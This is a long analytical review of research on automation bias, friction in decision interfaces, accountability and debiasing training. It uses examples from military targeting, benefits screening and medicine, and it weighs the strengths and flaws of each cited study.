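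It would be better to check whether users draw the right distinctions. Suppose independent reviewers with plenty of time examine 100 proposed strikes in a simulation and judge 20 of them unjustified. Officers then assess the same 100 with different displays. A measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which psychologists use for detection tasks, shows how well the officers tell the two kinds apart:

d′ = z(share of unjustified strikes refused) − z(share of justified strikes refused)

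Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Display | Unjustified strikes refused | Justified strikes refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols only | 10 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 1.64 |
| Symbols and faces | 16 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 1.37 |
| Symbols and facts about each person | 16 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 2.49 |

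Faces made these officers more reluctant to strike anyone, but slightly worse at telling which strikes were wrong. Facts made them better at it. The faces might still be worth having, because only four unjustified strikes would go ahead instead of ten, though officers would also refuse 20 more justified ones. Anyone who thinks a wrongful strike is more than about three times as bad as a wrongful refusal should prefer that result. The measure doesn't show how bad each mistake is, and a designer shouldn't decide that alone.

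The reviewers could share the officers' prejudices, so the designer should also swap the photographs between files. If officers spare a handsome man and condemn a plain one on identical evidence, the display has made their judgement worse, whatever the totals are. But their decisions should change when the file adds a second family to the building. In medicine, the patient's later history can partly replace the reviewers, since it shows which of the extra findings needed treatment. Turner counted findings for the 80% figure without separating the tumours from the harmless cysts.

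## Can an interface keep users thinking and answerable?

Facts about the people affected by a decision do not help a user who clicks "accept" before reading them. Designers have therefore experimented with friction, meaning steps that make the user think or act before accepting a recommendation. Researchers often call these steps "cognitive forcing functions", a term from medicine, where checklists and compulsory pauses interrupt a doctor's snap judgement.

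Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three kinds of friction. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for one with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice, which picked out the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for the advice. When the AI was wrong, the results for the ingredient to remove were:

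| How participants got the advice | Followed the wrong advice | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately, with an explanation | 64% | 8% |
| After some friction | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | No advice to follow | 49% |

Friction recovered just under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Overall accuracy was about the same, though, with people picking the right ingredient 57% of the time with friction and 56% without it. Friction therefore probably reduced accuracy a little when the advice was right, and the averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67%.

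That estimate is rough, but suppose it held for a system that was wrong in 5% of cases. In every 100 cases, friction would prevent about one mistake and cause about five, because people would also reject sound advice. Friction would not be worthwhile for routine paperwork, but it could be for a missile strike, where wrongly going ahead may be far more than five times as bad as wrongly holding back.

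Buçinca and colleagues found no reliable difference between the three kinds of friction. Participants rated the systems with friction as more complex, and those who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A company that chose a design by user preference would risk choosing the one that made users most likely to be misled by bad advice.

The researchers also worried that friction mainly helps people who enjoy hard thinking. Those people did gain more when both the removed ingredient and its replacement had to be right. But when only the removed ingredient counted, both groups improved by similar amounts (from 8% to 29%, and from 9% to 26%). A bigger concern is that the researchers excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. This is normal practice in online research, but it may have removed the people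 who click without looking, whom friction is meant to help.

### Friction with language models

More recent tests use chatbots, with mixed results. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People without help averaged 33% correct, and people who could consult ChatGPT averaged 49%. A third group, who could answer alone before seeing the same puzzle again with ChatGPT's help, averaged 67%.

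This result supports deciding first less strongly than it appears to, because ChatGPT's answers were always right. The third group consulted it about twice as often as the second, so friction seems to have made them use it more. That helps if people are ignoring good advice, but it doesn't show that they would resist bad advice. The third group also had two attempts at each puzzle, and some people might have improved on their second attempt without any help.

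In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, and planted an error in three of the plans. Before giving their verdict, some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both and some did neither. The paper's summary recommends the questions about assumptions as the most effective way to reduce overreliance.

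The results are less clear. In the raw figures, people who answered those questions judged the plans most accurately, but the difference was reliable only against people who considered a changed step, not against people who had no questions. A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, reversed the order. In that analysis, people who answered the questions had less than half the odds of judging accurately that people without questions had (an odds ratio of 0.45).

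The adjusted analysis also shows people as more accurate on the faulty plans than on the other tasks, but the raw figures show the opposite. The analysis may have accidentally counted mistakes as successes. If so, the questions about assumptions helped considerably; if not, they did harm. Designers should not rely on this result until Ghosh and colleagues resolve the discrepancy.

Friction has also failed in a task much closer to professional work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of friction failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The paper also cites five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the task alone.

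Ease of checking could explain why friction worked for meals but not for psychiatric risk. Someone who doubts the AI's advice about a meal can look at the plate, but looking at a patient won't show whether he will be violent next year. Friction gives people time or a reason to check, but they also need something to check against. A 30-second delay would hardly have helped the artillery targeter, who had almost nothing to check.

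Friction may also change how much people feel the result is their own. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six kinds with 24 people doing short writing tasks. One chatbot made users draft their own answer before it replied, another replied only with questions, and a third blurred its answer unless the user held down four keys at once. All six made the work slower and harder, but they also strengthened people's sense that the text was theirs.

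Holding down four keys requires no thought about the text, but it makes copying impractical. People therefore had to put the answer in their own words, which may be why they felt it was theirs. But someone can feel more responsible for a decision without having considered it more carefully. Chen and Gero found that friction was useful when the extra effort went into the task, and only got in the way when it went into managing the interface.

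### Questions and contrary evidence

Slowing users down is unlikely to help those who have already seen the contrary evidence and dismissed it. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) call dismissing the evidence "strong" automation bias and failing to look at it "weak" automation bias. Their example of the strong form is a radiologist who recognises two warning signs, a lung nodule's irregular edges and the patient's years of smoking. He still sends the patient home because the software has classed the nodule as benign and he thinks it knows better than he does.

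One of the two proposed remedies is a Reflection Machine, a program that questions the user about a recommendation, for example by asking what else could explain the scan or what the system may have overlooked. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that users are less likely to defer to such a program because it asks questions rather than supplying facts. This argument is only partly convincing, because a tired doctor could easily take a question like "Have you considered an infection?" as advice.

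A defeater is a prompt that gives the user a reason to doubt the recommendation. An "undercutting" defeater casts doubt on the data, perhaps by warning that a scan is blurred. A "rebutting" defeater presents evidence for a different conclusion, such as blood results that fit another disease better. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters for countering automation bias, and an experiment they cite suggests why. During a simulated engine fire, 75% of pilots whose automated checklist told them to shut down the wrong engine did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. The cockpit instruments already contradicted the automated advice, and a rebutting defeater could have shown the conflicting reading next to that advice.

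If software can find evidence against its own recommendation, though, someone could program it to change the recommendation instead. Defeaters are worthwhile only when a person can weigh that evidence better than the software. They may also create a new kind of omission error, because users who often see warnings may assume that a case without one is safe.

Both remedies are still largely proposals. Jovchevski and colleagues make a philosophical case for them and report no experiment of their own. The panel of evidence in the TADMUS display closely resembles a defeater, but nobody measured its effect separately. The questions about assumptions in Ghosh's experiment work like a simple Reflection Machine with a fixed script, and their effect is unclear. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that neither device suits decisions that people must make within seconds. They also accept that too many defeaters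 could overload users or lead them to ignore them all.

### Having to explain the decision

An organisation can also make users explain their decisions to someone else. Cummings hopes this will help because of a flight simulation study that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000. Participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer commission and omission errors and performed better overall.

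Jovchevski and colleagues report that accountability reduced errors only when people had to justify their overall performance or accuracy. People who were accountable only for a tracking task made more errors, as did those who were not accountable at all. Managers who hold staff accountable for the number of cases they clear should therefore not expect more careful decisions.

The simulation also made checking unusually worthwhile. The researchers told participants that the automated system was very reliable but not perfect, and that the other instruments were completely reliable, so anyone who noticed a conflict knew which to believe. Doctors and officers, however, often have to choose between two sources that could both be wrong.

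In an earlier experiment with professionals, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this in an analysis done after the fact. Feeling accountable may have made these pilots more careful, but careful pilots may also be more likely to say they feel accountable.

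The pilots may also have had little to gain, because an experimenter's request adds almost nothing to the accountability that already comes with flying passengers. The officers who worry Cummings also answer to superiors and courts already, so another form may not change how they decide. A form could be more useful in an office where nobody currently reviews individual decisions.

Accountability can even make judgement worse. In a 1989 study cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger found that people who had to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details. An official who wants to look thorough could likewise fill his explanation with facts that should not count.

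### Software that does not pose as a colleague

Cummings also worried that people treat a computer as an agent that can share the blame. Designers encourage this when they give software a name, a friendly manner or sentences that begin with "I". Telling users that they are dealing with a machine may not be enough. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) argues that people may still respond to fluent language as though a mind had produced it.

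*Resisting Humanization* (Rossi, Huyskes and Jorgensen, 2026) recounts how Chayn, a charity that supports survivors of gender-based violence, launched a chatbot called Little Window in 2017 to direct people to information on its website. In 2020, staff read the chat logs and found that many distressed users thought they were talking to a person, despite notices that it was a chatbot. Chayn took it offline. Its 2025 tool, Survivor AI, helps people ask websites to remove intimate images shared without their consent. It uses a language model but doesn't hold a conversation, and it shows users which steps involve the model.

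This is a sensible response to a real misunderstanding, but Rossi and colleagues describe a case without testing whether the new design changed how users felt or behaved. Chayn's users were also seeking help for themselves, whereas an officer or a benefits official decides about other people. Nyilasy's experiments with imagined bank employees are closer to the second situation, and they suggest that an interface could make users feel more responsible by making the software look less autonomous.

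Removing the software's humanlike features could also make it seem more authoritative. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which 84 students read identical advice and judged it more objective and rational when they thought it came from a computer system than from a person. If the software shows only a number, users have no humanlike persona to blame, but they may treat the number as a measurement and be reluctant to dispute it. Designers who remove the friendly persona should also show how often the number is wrong.

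### Explicit authorisation

The Patriot missile system acted unless an operator objected within ten seconds. A designer can instead make the system wait until someone authorises the action. The system then does nothing if nobody responds, so a person who never saw the case cannot be counted as having approved it.

A bare "accept" button satisfies this rule, as it did for the artillery targeter. A stronger design would make the user state what he is authorising, such as a strike on a particular building where three people may be asleep. The die-roll experiments suggest that having to state an act explicitly may discourage people from doing wrong. But those participants knew that false reports were wrong. Stating the act would not correct the belief of an officer who sincerely thinks a mistaken strike is right.

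Jovchevski and colleagues describe military designs that assign each moral decision to the stage of a mission when someone has the authority, knowledge and time to make it, which may be before the mission starts. This avoids a rushed approval at the end, but the facts can change in the meantime. If a family enters a target building after the commander has approved the strike, his approval no longer covers what is about to happen, and the system should require a new one.

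An authorisation step can also make a person formally accountable for a decision they had no real power to influence. This does not improve the decision, and it mainly benefits whoever would otherwise have taken the blame.

### A benefits screen before and after

Suppose software checks benefit claims and recommends suspending payments when it detects possible undeclared income. A woman's bank account shows a deposit of £1,900. It is back pay for work she did before her claim began, which the rules allow, but the software has flagged it. An official could meet her case on either of these invented screens:

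| Stage | Original screen | Redesigned screen |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | A cheerful assistant announces, "I've found a problem!" | The claim, the bank record and the relevant rule |
| First judgement | None | The official marks whether the deposit breaks the rule |
| Advice | "Suspend. Risk score: 87" | "Score: 87. Of every 100 past claims with this score, 60 broke the rules" |
| Contrary evidence | In another file | A payslip next to the score, dated before the claim began |
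| Decision | One click to accept, a written reason to reject | One sentence either way, naming the fact that settled it |
| Authorisation | None | "Stop this claimant's payments from Monday", above the official's name |
| Afterwards | The case disappears | The official sees the result of any appeal |

On the original screen, the official would probably suspend the payments within seconds, because the score makes fraud look almost certain and rejecting the advice takes extra work. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that people learn not to disagree when they have to justify only their disagreements. The redesigned screen makes both decisions take the same amount of work and shows the payslip where the official can hardly miss it.

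But the early judgement could backfire. An official who has already marked the deposit as suspicious may use the score of 87 to confirm his opinion and then explain away the payslip. Hussein Keke and colleagues note that people who notice a conflict sometimes think harder just to defend their first answer, and some of the TADMUS officers also clung to theirs. Asking for a provisional judgement, and making it easy to change, might reduce this risk.

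The redesigned process also takes longer. If the official handles 120 claims in a six-hour day, spending five minutes on each would take ten hours. But if the software recommends suspension in only 30 cases, and the official uses the longer process only for those and spends a minute on each of the other 90, the total is four hours. That is 67% of the day, just under Cummings and Guerlain's 70% limit.

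Concentrating friction on suspensions makes sense because a wrongly suspended claimant may be unable to pay her rent, while the office can often recover a mistaken payment later. However, officials will miss more of the claims that the software wrongly passes. They could use some of the remaining time to give the longer check to a small random sample of the claims it passes.

### Habit and ritual

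How an official uses the redesigned screen in his first week would tell us little about how he uses it in his hundredth. The meal experiment took participants 15 minutes on average, and Ghosh and colleagues' took about an hour. Ghosh and colleagues found that people often examined more of a plan's assumptions than they had to, but the task was new to them, and they were paid to take part, with a bonus for good feedback. An official who sees the same question 30 times a day may start answering it without reading it.

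*Who Does What?* (2026) mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians, who can come to ignore computer warnings when they see too many, and cites research suggesting that friction can make automation bias worse. Someone who has passed through several checks without paying attention may still feel that the decision has had enough scrutiny.

Written justifications can also become routine. After a month, the official will probably have found a sentence that satisfies every reviewer, such as "deposit inconsistent with declared income", and he can paste it into each case. He could also ask a chatbot to write his justifications. His records would look more thoughtful than they did under the original system, which would make careless decisions harder to spot.

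To counter this danger, Jovchevski and colleagues suggest that Reflection Machines ask unpredictable follow-up questions that depend on what the user has written. This would make a stock sentence less useful, but they concede that a user and a language model may gradually adapt to each other until the exchange becomes superficial. Managers could check for this by occasionally inserting a case with a known error and seeing whether the official's explanation mentions the error.

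In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed real users for much longer, spending three months with eight tutors on a university statistics course. Besides their usual teaching, the tutors reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and the course's 159 students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

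The tutors found the workload tolerable and felt free to do the task in their own way. They complained that the work was repetitive, that it gave them little contact with students or one another, and that they could not see whether their comments had any effect. The researchers made six changes to the interface for the last weeks of the course. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating. The tutors also valued a feature for sharing conversations with peers, but they still doubted that their comments mattered.

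The study had only eight tutors and no comparison group, so it can't show that the new features caused the improvement. Faas and colleagues also concentrated on how the tutors experienced the work rather than on how many of the AI's mistakes they caught. A filter might even reduce that number if tutors used it to avoid dull conversations. But the study is useful because it shows that boredom and a sense of futility bother people after the novelty has gone, and either could lead them to start clicking without reading.

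The tutors' doubts were also largely justified. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback before letting it affect students, so the team used it to update the assistant only once. A better screen might have made the tutors feel more useful, but their comments would still have had little effect on the assistant.

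## Does teaching people about a psychological effect protect their moral judgement?

Trainers can tell users about a psychological effect, for example that remote people seem less real, and trust them to allow for it. Users who could correct their own judgement in this way would be safer with any interface, even one whose designers knew nothing about moral buffers. In *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke argue that to correct an unwanted influence, people have to notice it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust their judgement.

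Suppose a benefits official suspects that a claimant's photograph has made him harsher, and this bothers him. He can't tell whether the photograph accounts for all of his doubts about the claim or a tenth of them. If he overestimates its effect, he will approve a claim he should have refused. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2010), Wilson and Brekke review experiments in which people were warned about a bias, and report contradictory results. In some, awareness removed the bias altogether, and in others people adjusted too little.

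Distance is harder to notice than most influences because it works through the absence of a feeling. An angry man can notice his anger and distrust it, but a planner who feels nothing about the people at a set of coordinates has no feeling to distrust. He may also not want to correct his detachment, since it makes the work bearable. If he does, he can't learn from the research how much to adjust, because even the ladybug experiments produced no reliable estimate of the effect's size. He can't summon concern at will, but he could follow a rule that compensates for its absence, such as asking for a second opinion whenever he has not seen who is in a building.

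Mental overload can make it harder for people to adjust their first reactions. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) describes an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people decided which AIDS patients deserved subsidised drugs. When a second task occupied their attention, both liberals and conservatives were less willing to help patients whom they blamed for their infection. Without the second task, liberals were as willing to help those patients as the others, but conservatives were still less willing. The liberals seem to have corrected their first reaction when they had attention to spare, while the conservatives perhaps saw no need to correct theirs.

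People also tend to think they are less biased than their peers, which psychologists call the "bias blind spot". A common explanation is that people judge others' bias by their behaviour but judge their own by introspection, which does not reveal it. An officer who learns on a course that screens make people callous may therefore accept this fully but think it applies to his colleagues more than to himself.

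### Two games and two videos

The best results for training come from a project funded by the US intelligence agencies' research arm. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in which people either watched a 30-minute video about three biases or played a computer game for about an hour. In one game, players search for a missing neighbour and have to make judgements that are prone to each bias. After each level, experts explain the biases, and players learn how biased their own choices were and practise on new problems.

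The first experiment covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and the fundamental attribution error (explaining what people do by their character and overlooking their circumstances). The second covered anchoring on the first number one considers, judging probability by resemblance, and assuming that other people think and feel as one does oneself. Bias scores fell as follows:

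| Experiment | Training | Fall straight after training | Fall at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Game | 46% | 35% after 8 weeks |
| First | Video | 19% | 20% after 8 weeks |
| Second | Game | 32% | 24% after 12 weeks |
| Second | Video | 26% | 19% after 12 weeks |

These are large effects for an hour's training. Researchers usually call a standardised effect of 0.8 large, and the first game's average effect was 1.68 immediately and 1.11 after eight weeks. Effects on some individual biases were weaker. The first game's effect on confirmation bias shrank from 1.09 to 0.58. The second video's effect on the tendency to assume that others are like oneself, which is probably the bias closest to moral judgement, shrank from 0.49 to 0.14.

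Everyone in these experiments had some training, so part of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test again. The first game taught only three of the six kinds of confirmation-bias problem in the test, but players also improved on the other three, which Morewedge and colleagues take as evidence that the training generalised. After eight weeks, however, the improvement was 0.65 on the problems the game had not taught and only 0.24 on those it had, which strengthens the concern about retesting. Players may have acquired a general habit of caution that outlasted the specific lessons, but practice at taking tests would also explain the result. Only a comparison with an untrained group could have distinguished the two explanations.

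The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable, because the researchers randomly assigned people to one or the other. In the first experiment, the game reduced bias more, but people who had watched the video were better at recognising biases in written examples and telling them apart. Straight after training, they scored 69 out of 100 on this, compared with 59 for people who had played the game. Being able to name a bias is clearly different from being able to resist it, and an employer who chose between the two using a quiz would have picked the training that reduced bias less. The game also took twice as long, which may explain some of its advantage.

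### Students who did not know it was a test

People behave better when they know that someone is checking for bias, so training has to work even when nothing reminds them of the training. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested this in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. They offered a debiasing game to business students at HEC Paris, who later had to solve a case in class without knowing that it was connected to the game.

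The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Each student ran a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race on a cold day. The rewards favoured racing, but a student who compared two graphs with different scales would see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold. Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had.

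The training therefore seems to have prevented about 13 bad decisions for every 100 students. This is a relative reduction of 19%, not the 29% in the paper's abstract. Most of the trained students still chose to race. The training achieved a useful gain in a single session, but an air force that got the same result with its planners would still need other safeguards.

Students chose their own sessions, which determined whether they played the game before or after the case, so keener or more careful students might have chosen earlier sessions. To check this, Sellier and colleagues looked only at students who played within three days before or after the case. The gap was wider among them, at 48.0% against 72.7%, which makes the concern less serious. However, the trained students also scored slightly higher on a test of how readily people question their first answer, either because the game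 had improved their scores or because they were more reflective to begin with.

The claim that the effect lasted is less convincing. Among the 57 students who had played at least six weeks earlier, 63.2% chose to race. This was not significantly worse than the recently trained students' result, but with so few students, it isn't clearly better than the untrained students' result either.

In their written reasons, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07) but not significantly more arguments against it. They seem to have become less inclined to build a case for the attractive option, rather than better at finding its faults. That would help an officer looking at a plausible target, provided he has the decisive evidence in front of him, as the students did.

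### Doctors who learned about their biases

Medical schools have tried similar training with less success. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, gave 145 final-year students at McMaster University a 90-minute seminar on two biases. One was to stop looking after finding one thing wrong with a patient, and the other was to choose a common diagnosis because it comes to mind easily. The students learned to watch for each bias, practised on cases and discussed where else it might arise. Another 46 students spent the time on private study.

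More than three weeks later, an exam included six cases that tested for these biases. When the patient had two problems, 52% of trained students and 48% of untrained students looked for the second. When the diagnosis was uncommon, 45% of each group got it right. The researchers also included patients with only one problem, to see whether the training made students search too much. It didn't, but 64% of trained students and 77% of untrained students found a second problem that wasn't there. Both groups were at least as likely to add a second diagnosis when it was wrong as when it was right, so encouraging all the students to look again would have produced many new mistakes.

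This study was also not randomised. The first eight groups to pass through the emergency department had the seminar and the next three did not. With so few untrained students, Sherbino and colleagues could reliably detect only a difference of at least 20 percentage points. They would probably have missed an improvement of 13 points, like the one in the racing case. Their results therefore rule out a dramatic benefit but not a smaller, worthwhile one. Sherbino and colleagues also suggest that the seminar may have suited experienced doctors better, because beginners already reason slowly and deliberately and have fewer snap judgements to correct.

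Other medical evidence is similar. O'Sullivan and Schofield ran a randomised trial of a tool that prompts doctors to reconsider a decision (*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*). Monash Health's *Cognitive Bias Scoping Review* (2019) describes what appears to be the same trial and reports that the tool had no measurable effect on bias, although it seemed to improve the quality of doctors' thinking when they reasoned aloud. How thoughtful people sound after a course may therefore be a poor guide to whether it reduced their bias.

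In *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, Norman (2016) concludes that teaching doctors to recognise biases does not reduce their errors, while helping them reorganise what they know about diseases has small but consistent benefits. Norman was one of Sherbino's co-authors, so his review is not independent of their study. But his explanation is persuasive, because a student who doesn't know what a dislocated fingertip looks like on an X-ray won't find one by searching with a more open mind. In the racing case, students needed no special knowledge to read the two graphs, which may be why general advice about bias helped them.

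A commander who distrusts his own detachment is closer to the medical student if he doesn't know who lives in the target building. He can resolve to take the residents more seriously, but he still won't know that they are there.

### Teaching people about sympathy

Confirmation bias and missed diagnoses involve errors about facts, where there is usually a right answer. Moral judgement often lacks one, and studying it professionally doesn't seem to prevent inconsistency. Morewedge and colleagues cite research by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which philosophers trained in logic were as inconsistent about similar moral dilemmas as academics without that training.

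The most direct attempt to teach people about an influence on their moral judgement concerns the "identifiable victim effect", the tendency to do more for one specific person than for people who appear only as statistics. The planner who spares the girl with a photograph on file would be showing this effect. In their first study, Small and colleagues paid 121 people at an American university $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave each person a letter from the charity Save the Children. Some letters described Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and included her picture. Others gave figures on hunger in several African countries.

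Half of the participants first read a short lesson. It explained that people react more strongly to specific people with problems than to statistics, and gave the example of "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas and attracted over $700,000 in donations. The average gifts were:

| | Letter about Rokia | Letter with statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Without the lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| With the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

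The lesson made people give almost equally in response to the two letters by more than halving what they gave to Rokia. Gifts to the millions described in the other letter barely rose. Across both letters, the average gift fell from $2.00 to $1.31.

The lesson didn't tell people what to correct, so it would be wrong to call this a failure of correction. Small and colleagues point out that nobody can say how much a person ought to give, so the bias is only that people care inconsistently. Participants could have become consistent by giving $2.83 in both cases. To check whether the lesson's wording had lowered gifts, the researchers ran a second study in which they told some participants that people give "less" to statistics instead of "more" to individuals. Gifts were low with either wording, though there was no untaught group for comparison.

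Small and colleagues think that deliberate thought can suppress sympathy more easily than create it. In their third study, adding the statistics to the letter about Rokia reduced the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. In the fourth, people gave Rokia less after doing arithmetic than after answering questions about their feelings, but neither exercise changed what they gave in response to the statistics.

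If they are right, training users to counter the effects of distance faces a serious difficulty. Users feel too little for remote people, as readers did for the people in the second letter, whom the lesson did not help. A course on sympathy and distance might instead teach users to discount the few people they can see. An officer who has learned that faces distort judgement could ignore a photograph of a child in a target building and believe he had judged well.

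The lesson did not significantly change how upset, sympathetic or morally responsible people said they felt, which counts against the simple explanation that it suppressed their feelings. They may have felt much the same about Rokia but decided that the feeling was a poor guide to giving. That would be slightly better for a trainer, since someone who still has the feeling can be persuaded to act on it.

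### When the effect fails to appear

All of this assumes that the identifiable victim effect is real. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the original study in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2024) and found no sign of the effect. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's public atlas of replications, lists theirs as a failed replication. In the original study, reading about Rokia rather than the statistics explained about 6% of the variation in giving that the other factors left unexplained. In the replication, the figure was zero to three decimal places, with an upper margin of error of 0.3%. The lesson made no reliable difference either, as one would expect if there was no effect to correct.

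Maier and colleagues asked people about imaginary donations, while the people in the original studies gave away money they had just been paid. Sympathy might matter more when people are giving their own money, so the replication doesn't prove that the original result was a fluke. Small and colleagues also found Rokia's advantage in more than one study, though the gap in their first study rests on about 30 people in each group. The experiment with videos about Somalia used real money too, and its stories about individuals did not raise reliably more than its charts. A replication of a different experiment tested about 2,000 Americans and also found that they were no more willing to contribute to a single identified victim than to an unidentified one.

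It is therefore still worth guarding against the possibility that insight makes people callous, but the finding is no longer reliable. The replication also exposes a problem with Wilson and Brekke's conditions, which assume that the influence to be corrected exists. Confidently teaching people about an influence that doesn't exist, or that affects only some of them, could introduce an error where there was none. Participants who gave less to Rokia because a researcher told them about other people's inconsistency may have been consistent already.

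A course on distance would carry the same risk, because a general warning can make users more reluctant to act without helping them judge when they should. The evidence that screens make people more willing to harm others is mixed, and some drone crews are acutely aware of the people they watch. Telling such a crew that they are probably too detached might make them refuse strikes they should carry out, or add guilt to an already heavy burden.

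### What armies teach

Armies teach soldiers rules of conduct more often than they teach them psychology. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner et al., The Lancet, 2011) assessed a programme that taught such rules. About halfway through a US Army brigade's 15-month tour in Iraq, its leaders showed the soldiers film clips and led discussions about how to treat civilians.

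The researchers ran anonymous surveys of 397 soldiers before the training and 421 about three months after it. The share who reported unnecessarily damaging or destroying private property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%. The share who said they would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. These changes are bigger than those most of the laboratory experiments produced, and they concern real conduct in a war.

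However, every soldier in the brigade was due to have the training, so there was no similar untrained unit to compare them with. Violence in Iraq was generally declining in those months, and soldiers who see less combat have fewer occasions to misbehave. Warner and colleagues found that the amount of combat a soldier had seen was the strongest predictor of unethical conduct. Soldiers who had just heard their commanders condemn misconduct may also have been more reluctant to admit to it, even on an anonymous form. The study makes it plausible that the training helped, but it can't show how much of the change the training caused.

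This is even weaker evidence on whether people can correct their own biases, because the programme hardly depended on their doing so. When a sergeant tells his men that he will not tolerate looting, he changes what they expect to happen if they loot. The rise in willingness to report others may be the most valuable result, because it does not depend on self-correction either. People notice bias in others more easily than in themselves, and a programme that encourages them to watch one another makes use of that difference rather than trying to remove it. But four in ten still did not say they would report a comrade, and an operator working alone at a screen may have no comrade close enough to notice.

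Emilie Caspar and colleagues (2020) studied something closer to felt responsibility in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency and outcome processing*. Participants could give another person painful electric shocks for money, sometimes by choice and sometimes on the experimenter's orders. The researchers measured the sense of agency through intentional binding and recorded how strongly participants' brains responded to the outcome.

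Working in a strict hierarchy seemed to weaken both, even when participants were free to choose. Officers later in their training were an exception and showed a stronger sense of agency. Caspar and colleagues suggest that people might learn this sense of agency, perhaps because officers' training teaches them to take responsibility for what they and their subordinates do.

This would encourage anyone who wants to use training to counter moral buffers, and it seems at odds with Cummings's belief that educated officers are especially at risk. But the researchers compared different people at one point in time rather than following the same people through training. Those who become officers differ from privates in education and ambition, and cadets who dislike responsibility may leave before the later stages. To show that training made the difference, researchers would have to measure the same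 cadets before and after it, alongside similar people who did not have it.

Intentional binding is also a limited measure. It often disagreed with people's own statements in the experiments on computers and agency, and a strong result does not mean that someone will refuse a bad order. An officer could feel that an act was entirely his own and be proud of it. None of Caspar's participants worked with a machine that recommended whom to shock, so the study leaves open whether a sense of agency acquired under human command would persist when software has already chosen the targets.

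## Does training stop users deferring to automated advice?

Cummings thought that training could do more about automation bias than about a lost sense of responsibility. But the bias can be hard to resist. She reports that in an experiment Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 1999, 39 of 40 participants made commission errors, which means they followed wrong automated advice, even though they could have checked it.

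Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map for 100 events that needed a response. Half had an automated aid that announced the events and told them which button to press. The aid failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction six times. Skitka had told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always correct.

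On average, the students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. (The percentages imply that Skitka had results for 39 people, so the count should probably be 38 of 39.) Cummings's claim that participants "almost always" followed wrong advice is too strong, because about a quarter of them followed it no more than twice. The aid also led to omission errors. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it.

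Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall (88.67 of 100, compared with 83.68 without it), so an employer would want to keep the aid and train people to catch its mistakes.

### Warnings, explanations and orders to check

A trainer can warn users that a system makes mistakes, order them to check every recommendation, explain why people fail to check, or let them practise with a system that fails. A warning is the easiest of these to give and seems to have the least effect. Skitka's students were warned and believed the warning, guessing that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Doubting a system in general evidently doesn't make people check it in a particular case. Skitka had no unwarned group, though, so the warning may have prevented some errors.

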